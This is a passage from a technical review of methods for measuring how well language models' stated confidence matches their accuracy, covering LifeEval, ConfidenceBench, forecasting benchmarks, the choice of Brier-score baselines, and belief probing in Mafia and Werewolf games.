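The mean stated probability is also a weighted average, and the ECE is still the weighted sum of the gaps. If every phrase stood for a single number, the method would reduce to the ordinary ECE. Spreading the cases out makes the estimate less sensitive to the number of bins. Wang, Lam and colleagues used 100 bins.

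When a model uses few phrases, the generalized ECE can be above 0 even if the mean probability assigned to each phrase matches the observed frequency. Suppose a model answers "maybe" for 100 statements and half of them are true. If "maybe" means exactly 0.5, the ECE is 0. If "maybe" is instead represented by the density 6s(1 − s) over probabilities s, one of the beta distributions the method uses, and the scale is divided into two bins at 0.5, half the weight of each statement falls in each bin. The mean stated probabilities are then 0.31 and 0.69, the observed frequency in both bins is 0.5, and the ECE is 0.19. The calculation treats the vagueness of the word as if the model had stated various probabilities unrelated to the outcomes, so values from this method are not directly comparable with an ECE computed from numerical probabilities.

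Wang, Lam and colleagues first applied the method to people. They took 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital, each made up of a chest X-ray report and a more detailed CT report on the same patient. They treated the phrases in the X-ray reports as forecasts and the CT findings as outcomes. The method can also be used to find phrase replacements that improve calibration. For instance, an overconfident radiologist or language model might be told to change 30 percent of its uses of "likely" to "maybe", which is easier to follow than an instruction to lower a probability from 0.75 to 0.68.

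### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty

In Michael and colleagues' preregistered study, the average overconfidence of nine points depended on the mix of easy and hard questions. Their question sets also differed in subject, so they designed LifeEval to vary only difficulty. In this test, the model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

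Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability that a guess k is within r years:

P(within r years) = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Most tests supply only an outcome of 0 or 1 for each case, but LifeEval supplies a probability, which removes the random variation in outcomes that inflates the ordinary ECE. Michael and colleagues listed this scoring method as a departure from their preregistration.

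The models' overconfidence about the one-year range gave way to underconfidence about the 20-year range, where they stated 80.5 percent on average and the actual probability was 92.0 percent. The averages conceal a large difference between the five models that their developers market as reasoning models and the six others:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
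| Mean stated probability | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of stated and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated values that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Both groups guessed about equally well, so the difference lies almost entirely in the stated probabilities. The fourth row shows how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. For a model with near-optimal guesses, a value of 1 means that its stated probability does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996 and stated about 80 percent on average, whether its guess had to be within one year of the correct answer or within twenty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a value of 0.05.

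This doesn't prove that reasoning causes better calibration, because the two groups also differ in size, age and training. LifeEval is also unusually well suited to models that can calculate, and the life tables may have been in the training data. The nine-point average comes from models from 2024 and 2025, an earlier generation than the strongest models of late 2026.

### Small models that are nearly always certain

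Small models can state high confidence so often that the number carries almost no information about whether an answer is right. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions, using a minimal prompt for its confidence as a percentage. It stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7 percent of them and got 57.2 percent right. The area under the ROC curve was 0.554, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. Cacioli also cites his earlier finding that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time. Both findings come from preprints by one researcher, and a more elaborate prompt might have produced a wider range of numbers.

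Wang, Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in newer small models. They sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Gemma4-E2B, which all state their confidence after reasoning. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers had a stated probability below 0.5, and confidence was concentrated at a few high values even for wrong answers.

Rewarding calibration directly helps, but less than one might expect. In one method that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested, the model receives a reward of z − (c − z)² for each answer, where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the model's stated probability. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty, so the reward favours honest probabilities. But the model learns only from the probabilities it states. If it almost always states 0.95 or 1, it rarely states 0.3, even when 0.3 would earn a higher reward, so training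 rarely reinforces the lower number. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics and from 0.47 to 0.31 on general questions. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a harder set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

To fix this, they first train the model on a balanced range of probabilities. The target for each answer is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the outcome of that attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If half of the attempts succeed, a right answer gets a target of 0.75 and a wrong one 0.25. With this preparation, the ECE after the same reward training fell to 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on general questions.

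Cacioli's experiment accidentally illustrates the need for low targets. Following his preregistered plan, he first trained Gemma only on questions where its most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were 95 percent, and its confidence became even less informative. When he added the questions it got wrong, the area under the curve rose to 0.774, a result he labels exploratory. The model now stated either 5 or 95 percent. But 22.3 percent of the answers it rated at 5 percent were right, and only 77.1 percent of those it rated at 95 percent were, so its ECE was still about 0.18. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 7.5 points.

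### Why stated confidence runs high

Human feedback is one plausible cause. If people prefer confident answers, training on their preferences will reward high numbers whether or not the answers are right. Michael and colleagues suggest this, and also attribute the frequent use of round numbers to imitation of human writing. Under either explanation, the model could still have information about whether its answers are right, and there is good evidence that it often does. In Cacioli's study, a probe that read Gemma's internal activations separated right from wrong answers with an area under the curve of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the stated confidence.

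Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for where this information is lost. They trained two linear probes on the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Each probe defines a direction in activation space, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar concluded that the model has an internal estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

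The right angle is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two randomly chosen directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular directions can also make correlated predictions if the activations along them vary together. Miao and Ungar instead compared the average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, and found some overlap, with the similarity reaching 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B.

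That second comparison also depended on the prompt. The similarity was 0.26 when the prompts asked the model only how confident it was of answering correctly. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the activations associated with high confidence pointed away from those associated with accuracy. Tian and colleagues got better one-guess results when the answer and the probability came together, but the two findings are hard to compare directly. The studies used different models, and Tian and colleagues asked their separate question after the model had answered, while Miao and Ungar asked theirs without an answer.

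Miao and Ungar got more direct evidence by changing the activations. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the confidence direction, its average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 18 percent at one extreme to 86 percent at the other, compared with 45 percent without the intervention. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to push on each question, and reported a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration. The method requires access to the model's activations, so someone who can only ask a chat model for a number can't use it.

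## Constant-predictor baselines in language-model benchmarks

Whether a language model appears to have skill can depend on the choice of baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,502 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the model's Brier score was 0.234. That is better than the 0.25 scored by a forecaster who states 0.5 for every question, but worse than the 0.216 scored by one who always states the share of questions that resolved "yes".

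Choosing a constant baseline is harder when a benchmark scores a model's confidence in its own answers, because the base rate is then the model's accuracy, which differs from model to model.

### ConfidenceBench

For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-choice questions and kept them private so that they wouldn't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each type:

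- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- mathematics, where a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

The prompt is to give an answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is right, with a note that 25 means a random guess. Fifteen models answered all the questions three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

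If a model refuses or gives an unusable reply, the scoring rule substitutes a random answer with a confidence of 25 percent. This keeps models from gaining by refusing the hardest questions, but a model that refused everything would score about 0.1875, the same as the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline.

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures. They give the Brier score of a constant predictor that always states the model's accuracy as its probability, and the model's skill score relative to that predictor.

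| Respondent | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Own-accuracy constant | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
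| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
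| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the two best models score far better than 0.1875, while five of the fifteen score worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the worst by a wide margin. Nearly all of its stated probabilities are either close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent, and its accuracy hardly changes with them. On the unknowable questions, by contrast, models tended to state 25 percent even though they guessed right more often than that.

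Small differences in the table mean little. Across the three runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had a standard deviation of 0.012, and this doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 200 questions. A single volunteer also can't establish how people in general would do. It is unclear whether the published scores include refusals, because the results table counts only replies that weren't refusals. GPT-5 Nano refused 112 of 600 times, and if its score of 0.133 leaves those out, including them would raise it to about 0.143.

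### What the 0.1875 baseline measures

The baseline of 0.1875 comes from picking one of the four options at random and stating a probability of 0.25 each time. On average, a quarter of these answers are right, so the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

This imaginary guesser gives different answers from the model, so its probabilities are about different propositions. Stating 0.25 for each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers would score 0.143 + (0.25 − 0.827)², or about 0.476. A model can therefore beat the baseline by answering well, by stating good probabilities, or both.

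A predictor that states its own accuracy a for every answer scores a(1 − a), even though its stated probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This score is below the baseline of 0.1875, and therefore better, whenever a is above 75 percent. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had given the same answers but stated 0.827 for each, it would have scored 0.143, better than the baseline and eight of the fifteen models. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24 and fails the baseline.

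The own-accuracy constant removes this advantage and changes several findings. Claude Opus 4.1 scores worse than 0.1875 but beats its own constant, as does Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly ties with its constant. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do worse than theirs, Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly. The two leading models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have the same Brier score but skills of 0.44 and 0.28, respectively. The human ranks third by Brier score but has the highest skill, at 0.50.

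The own-accuracy constant is easier to beat than the 0.1875 baseline for respondents whose accuracy is below 75 percent, and stricter only for the most accurate models. The human's constant scores 0.208, so the human's skill would be 0.44 instead of 0.50 if measured against 0.1875.

The skill score is also a poor basis for ranking models overall, because it gives no credit for accuracy. Someone who wants correct answers may still prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.6. As accuracy a approaches 100 percent, the constant predictor's Brier score, a(1 − a), approaches 0, so small changes in the model's Brier score produce large changes in skill. The skill score is undefined for a model that is always right.

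A respondent can also beat the own-accuracy constant just by recognising the type of question. The human got 92 percent of the spatial questions right, 88 percent in mathematics, 56 percent in word lookup and 28 percent of the unknowable questions. (These figures average 66 percent, not the 70.5 percent reported overall, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Stating 0.66 every time would give a Brier score of 0.224, while stating the accuracy for each type would give 0.157. The human scored 0.105, which is a skill of 0.53 against the single constant and 0.33 against the accuracies by type. Much of the apparent self-knowledge could therefore come from knowing which types of question are easier.

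A ranking by Brier skill can also add little to a ranking by accuracy. *XDecideBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models in several languages, uses Brier skill as its main score. On its development tests, the ranking of ten models by Brier skill had a Kendall correlation of 0.96 with their ranking by accuracy corrected for guessing. If there were no ties, the two rankings ordered only one of the 45 pairs of models differently.

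### One minus the ECE

Rabanser and colleagues measure the calibration of AI agents as 1 minus the ECE. This index has the opposite fault from the random-guess baseline, because an agent that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every task gets a perfect score of 1.

They are aware of the problem, and describe a code-reviewing agent that gives about 70 percent confidence to every review, whether the bug it has flagged is real or not. They also compare an agent that always states 70 percent with one that states 95 percent when it is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. If both agents are right 70 percent of the time, the three measures are:

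| Measure | Always 0.70 | 0.95 if right, 0.30 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ECE | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The calibration index alone would rank the uninformative constant agent first, but the other two measures reverse the order. As printed, the formula for discrimination counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure, so it would give the constant agent 0. The usual convention counts a tie as half, which would give 0.5. The difference matters for agents that state only a few round numbers, because they produce many ties.

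Rabanser and colleagues count 1 minus the Brier score towards their overall score, and this measure also needs a baseline. An agent with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence gets 1 − a(1 − a), which is never below 0.75. It gets 0.76 if it is right 60 percent of the time and 0.91 if it is right 90 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of raw accuracy, but this one can rise simply because the agent succeeds more often.

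The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

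Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained for calibration deliberately. Rising accuracy could also have lowered ECE. If an agent always states 0.95, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.03 as its accuracy rises from 65 to 92 percent, even if it learns nothing about its errors. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* acknowledges that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

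Comparing the ECE with that of random numbers doesn't solve this. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for three models on seven question sets. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a higher ECE than random numbers on four of the sets, including 0.521 against 0.344 on competition mathematics. Those results show poor calibration, but a lower ECE than random numbers is little evidence of good calibration. For a model with accuracy a, confidence drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has an expected ECE of 0.5 − a(1 − a) in a large sample. On the easy arithmetic problems of GSM8K, random numbers had an ECE of 0.439 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.018 for its stated confidence. The 0.439 implies an accuracy of over 90 percent, so always stating 0.95 would also have given a much lower ECE than random numbers.

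### Forecasting benchmarks

Forecasting benchmarks score probabilities of events, so all models share a base rate, but the benchmarks use different baselines. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists a predictor that draws its probabilities at random from 0 to 1, which gets a Brier score of about 0.333. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives 0.25, the score for always stating 0.5, as a reference point. A forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 this way, so the random predictor is too weak to be of much use as a baseline.

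Li and colleagues chose the base rate instead of 0.5 because "yes" and "no" are not equally common on Polymarket. They drew 3,000 resolved questions and gave the models only the question, without any search or market prices. About half of the questions resolved after June 2025:

| Model | Brier score | Skill against 0.5 | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
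| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

The skill scores are calculated from the reported figures. All six models beat a constant prediction of 0.5. The four Claude models also beat a constant prediction of the base rate, by a clear but modest margin. Qwen2.5-32B is statistically indistinguishable from that baseline, and Qwen2.5-7B is significantly worse.

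Some of these questions resolved before the training cutoffs of three of the Claude models, so those models could have remembered the answers. Memory probably doesn't explain the result, however, since Opus 4.1 has the earliest cutoff of the four and the best score.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reported worse results for five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Forty percent of the questions resolved "yes", so always predicting 40% gives a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a reported skill of 0.057. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the lowest skill, at −0.799.

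Some of that failure seems to come from a misunderstanding of what the number meant. Nel's prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 for only one question. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes", almost all its answers should have been "yes" and about 40 percent of them should have been right, but 65.3 percent were right. It must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in "no".

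Nel's other figures support the reading that GPT-5.2 was stating confidence in its own answers. In the reliability data, only 33.7 percent of the questions to which it gave 90 or more had the expected outcome, but a separate table shows that its answers were wrong only 27.7 percent of the time when its confidence exceeded 90 percent. If so, GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, with a mean confidence of about 80 percent, but its skill of −0.799 is a poor measure of its forecasts. Opus 4.5 used the whole range from 0 to 100, as intended. The comparison between the two models therefore partly measures how they interpreted the instruction.

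A single base rate can also be too easy to beat when a benchmark mixes different kinds of question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers 50 questions with a base rate of 50 percent and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5 percent. A forecaster who always states the overall rate, 0.275, gets a Brier score of 0.199. A forecaster who states 0.5 for the first kind and 0.05 for the second gets 0.149, a skill of 0.25 relative to the constant forecast, without knowing anything about any particular event.

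Averaging Brier scores over such a mixture also rewards improvements on rare events less than improvements on the others. In the same example, a forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but states 0.5 for the rest scores 0.125. Another, who knows only the base rate for rare events but improves the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, scores better, at about 0.10. Computing the skill for each kind and then averaging reverses the order, giving 0.5 for the first forecaster and 0.2 for the second. Neither average suits every purpose, so a benchmark should report results for each kind separately.

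The baseline can also be a real forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) measured skill on 4,974 questions against a calibrated forecast from an external source, which had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best language model on its own scored 0.0946, half the score of the Claude models above, but its skill was −25 percent because the external forecast was a much harder baseline to beat. Combining the external forecast with language models' forecasts still improved on it by about 3 percent, so the models contributed some information.

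Questions with several possible outcomes need a different baseline. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) adds up the squared errors over all K outcomes, so a uniform forecast scores 1 − 1/K. With four outcomes this is 0.75, four times the baseline of 0.1875 in ConfidenceBench, which scores only the probability of the chosen answer. The uniform baseline rises from 0.5 for two outcomes to 0.9 for ten, so an average over questions with different numbers of outcomes needs a baseline computed for each question.

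### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess, stating 1/K | Do the answers and probabilities together beat knowing nothing? |
| Always 0.5 | Do the probabilities of yes-or-no events beat an even chance? |
| The model's own accuracy | Do the stated probabilities help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones? |
| The base rate of the events | Do the probabilities improve on treating every event alike? |
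| A separate base rate for each kind of question | Does the model know anything beyond the kind of question? |
| An existing forecast | Would it be better to use the model instead? |

Poor calibration can hide useful information, so the evaluator should also report a measure of discrimination or recalibrate the probabilities on other data before comparing them with the baseline.

The own-accuracy constant uses hindsight, like any base rate counted after the test. Lin and colleagues' 2026 study of agents shows how much hindsight can matter. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B searched for the answers to 300 questions and, after each step, stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Its stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.125 and a Brier score of 0.251, compared with 0.046 and 0.228 for a baseline that used only the step number. The agent discriminated slightly better,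 with an area under the ROC curve of 0.591 against 0.562. None of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, the Brier score of its stated probabilities was 0.054 worse than the baseline's, and that difference remained significant after correction.

Lin and colleagues then added the total number of steps to the baseline, and its Brier score improved to 0.204. Runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for runs that reached the limit of six. But nobody knows at an agent's second step how many more it will take, so the researchers based their conclusions on the step number alone.

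## Measuring beliefs in hidden-role games

Mafia and Werewolf are two versions of the same party game. A few players secretly belong to a hidden side, the Mafia or the werewolves, and know who their partners are. The others, the villagers, know only their own roles. Each night the hidden side kills a player, and each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to eliminate. The villagers win if they eliminate the whole hidden side, and the hidden side wins once it has as many players left as the villagers. Some villagers may have special powers. For example, a doctor protects one player each night, and a seer learns whether one player is a werewolf.

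Hidden-role games suit the study of calibration because the program that runs the game assigns and records each player's role, so an evaluator can check whether a claim such as "Casey is Mafia" is true. If the program assigns roles at random, no model can have memorised the answer. Evidence arrives one message at a time, so the evaluator can repeat a question and see how the model's answer changes. Some players also lie, so a model has to judge how far to trust what it reads.

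### From the game to the reliability diagram

The evaluator must first make sure that players can't see the roles they are estimating. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-player Werewolf system in which only the engine stores the true roles. Before each decision, the system writes out the public events and whatever that player's role entitles it to know. The player's model receives only this text, so the system doesn't rely on instructing the model to ignore what it shouldn't know.

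The evaluator then decides whom to ask, and when. Smolin and Wilder took the view of a player who was not a werewolf, because a werewolf already knows the answer. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, 2026) questions every living player after every public message and every private night action. This can show which message changed a player's beliefs, but in one set of games the questions took 631 model calls per game, compared with 27 for the play itself.

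Asking a player a question can also change the game. If the player answers that Casey is probably Mafia, that answer becomes part of its context (the text the model receives before its next move) and may make it more likely to accuse Casey. Karpov's system therefore asks each question in a temporary copy of the context, then deletes the copy. If the model's interface keeps no memory between calls, the game should proceed as it would have without the questions, apart from any effects on the provider's side that Karpov can't observe.

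Other studies connect the belief question more closely to play. The Werewolf prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) give a player its current belief and ask for an updated one together with its vote, so the belief becomes an input to the game. A higher number means that a player is more likely to be good, so an evaluator would have to reverse the scale before comparing it with the outcome "is a werewolf". *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) uses a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. Each reply contains both the model's move and where it thinks the opponent's royal piece is. This records the belief at the moment of action, but choosing the move and stating the belief may influence each other.

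The evaluator can also question models after the games are over. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, recorded 200 games and then showed 40 open models what a villager-side player had seen just before and just after an accusation. The questions couldn't affect the play, and every model judged the same games, which makes the models easier to compare. But the models judged discussions they hadn't taken part in.

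The scale ran from −3 for a player who seemed strongly village-side to +3 for one who seemed strongly wolf-side. Ratings on this scale can show discrimination, which is how well a model distinguishes wolves from villagers. Models with more than 10 billion parameters rated true wolves about 1.3 points higher than true villagers, compared with 0.8 for the smallest models. Calibration can't be measured this way because a rating such as +2 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency.

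The copies keep the questions from affecting the game, but earlier answers can still influence later ones. Yang and colleagues showed each model its first rating when they asked how the accusation had changed it, and they acknowledge that this may have anchored the second answer. Karpov likewise inserted a player's previous role assessment into the next question.

The evaluator next extracts the answers and compares them with the engine's record. Many replies may be unusable. In the same set of games, the program could read answers to only 13,815 of Karpov's 20,199 questions. The main results were similar in ten games where almost every answer was readable, which is some evidence that the lost answers didn't distort them. In an older set of games, a 400-token limit had cut off 73 percent of the role assessments. The repair program kept only the part before the cut, so players near the end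 of a list were more likely to be missing.

Before plotting anything, the evaluator should remove cases where the player already knows the answer. At the start of a seven-player game with two Mafia, the five players on the villagers' side can make 30 judgments about whether another player is Mafia, and the two Mafia players can make 12. The Mafia players can get all 12 right by stating 0 or 1. If the villagers' judgments have an ECE of 0.20 and none share a bin with those 12, pooling all 42 lowers the ECE to 0.14, even though no player has become better at inferring roles.

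A player's knowledge depends on the rules and on what has happened so far. A seer knows the roles it has checked, and everyone knows an eliminated player's role if the game reveals it. Private knowledge is more complicated in Avalon, a related game in which hidden evil players can sabotage team missions. As *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes, most evil players learn one another's identities, and a good player called Merlin learns who most of the evil players are. In some versions, another good player, Percival, sees two possible Merlins without knowing which is real. The rules alone then justify a probability of 0.5 for each, so the first answer from a model playing Percival tests whether it understands the rules, not whether it can read the other players.

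The rules can also reveal the answer for part of a game. In Joshi's chess variant, the original king must hold royal status until each side's fourth turn, so Joshi excludes the opening moves from scoring.

The evaluator then bins and plots the remaining pairs as in any other reliability diagram.

### A role guess or a probability for every player

One way to measure a model's beliefs is to have it guess each player's role and state its confidence, for example "Casey: Villager, 70". The stated confidence is the probability that the model's own guess is correct, and a reliability diagram shows how often guesses at each confidence level are correct.

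The guess gives limited information about whether Casey is Mafia. A confidence of 0.7 in "Villager" leaves 0.3 for all the other roles together. If Casey could also be the doctor, the probability that Casey is Mafia could be anything from 0 to 0.3. The accuracy of role guesses also depends on how common each role is. In a seven-player game with two Mafia, one doctor and four villagers, a villager with no evidence who calls all six other players villagers is right about three of them.

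The alternative is to ask for the probability that each player is Mafia. These probabilities must add up to the number of hidden opponents. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) treats the fixed number of evil players in Avalon as a hard constraint on which role assignments are possible. To see what this implies for probabilities, let Yᵢ be 1 if player i is Mafia and 0 if not, and let K be the number of Mafia among the players in question. Then

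Σ pᵢ = Σ P(Yᵢ = 1) = E[Σ Yᵢ] = K

The last step holds because every possible assignment of roles contains exactly K Mafia players, and it doesn't require the roles to be independent.

Suppose a villager faces six other players, two of whom are Mafia, and gives their probabilities of being Mafia as 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 3.0 instead of 2, so they average 0.5, although only a third of the six are Mafia. The probabilities are too high by 0.17 on average whichever two players are Mafia, so an evaluator can detect this kind of error without knowing the roles.

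Multiplying each number by 2/3 would correct the total, but the evaluator would then be measuring something the model didn't state. Scaling can also produce probabilities above 1. If a model gives 0.9 to one player, 0.1 to another and 0 to the rest, doubling the numbers to reach a total of 2 turns the 0.9 into 1.8. It is therefore better to score the original numbers and report how far their sum is from K.

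Probabilities can have the correct total without being informative. A uniform prior of one third for each player, for example, adds up to 2. Separate probabilities also don't describe everything a player might believe. Suppose one villager thinks the Mafia are either Ann and Bob or Cal and Dee, with equal probability, and another thinks any two of the four are equally likely. Both state 0.5 for each of the four. If Ann turns out to be Mafia, the first villager should be certain that Bob is too, while the second should give him a probability of one third.

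Joshi uses a format between the two. The model lists the most likely squares for the hidden royal piece, gives each a probability, and assigns the remainder to "some other piece". The probabilities sum to 1 because there is only one hidden royal piece. A square the model doesn't list has no probability of its own, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model rejected that square, never considered it, or ran out of places on the list.

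### Statements from one game are not independent

A few dozen games can produce thousands of scored answers, but these contain much less information than answers to the same number of unrelated questions. The players may judge Casey after each of 20 messages, but Casey's role is the same all 20 times. A persuasive liar can mislead every villager at once. The players' roles also depend on one another because the number of Mafia is fixed.

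A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If each game supplies m answers, and the correlation between two outcomes from the same game is ρ, then n answers are worth about

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 35 games supply 20 role guesses each, for a total of 700, and 61 percent are right. If the guesses were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, the 700 guesses are worth about 146, and the standard error is 4.0 points. Asking more often hardly helps. However many guesses each game supplied, 35 games with this correlation could never be worth more than 175 independent guesses.

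An evaluator can compute a bootstrap interval by resampling whole games, which doesn't require estimating ρ. For 32 games, each resample draws 32 games at random with replacement and keeps every answer from each of them.

Karpov used this method. Players ranked the others by suspicion, and the player at the top changed in 48.7 percent of 2,583 consecutive pairs of rankings. Treating the pairs as independent would give an interval of about 46.8 to 50.6 percent. Resampling whole games gave 45.1 to 52.8 percent, which is twice as wide, so for this measure the 2,583 pairs gave about as much precision as 650 independent pairs would.

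Resampling can't make up for having very few games. Few of Karpov's games lasted into a fourth round. By then the villagers' side correctly identified 93.5 percent of the remaining Mafia, but the interval ran from 50 to 100 percent. Resampling games also doesn't show how much the results would vary with another model or prompt.

### MafiaScope

MafiaScope is an open system for playing Mafia with language models and questioning them during the game. Karpov presents the published results mainly to demonstrate what the system can measure, not to characterize one model. The results come from 32 seven-player games between copies of DeepSeek's chat model, 21 in English and 11 in Russian. Karpov also replayed one of the games 30 times to see which of three messages had led to a villager's elimination, starting five replays just before each message and five just after it. With so few replays from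 each point, the differences could easily be due to chance.

The players answer several questions in private. For every other player, they give a role or "Unknown", a confidence from 0 to 100, and a reason. They also rank the others by suspicion, state their plans, predict what each player thinks of them, and guess the others' personalities. Only the role assessments can be scored directly against the engine's record.

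The players made 994 role guesses with a confidence of 80 or more. Only 54.6 percent were right, about 30 points below their mean confidence. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The standard error is 1.6 points if the guesses are independent, and would still be only about 3.5 points if the effective sample size were a fifth of the number of guesses.

At lower levels of confidence, the accuracy was only a little worse:

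| Stated confidence | Role guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 360 | 46.4% |
| 40–59 | 2,320 | 43.0% |
| 60–79 | 3,338 | 46.0% |
| 80–100 | 994 | 54.6% |

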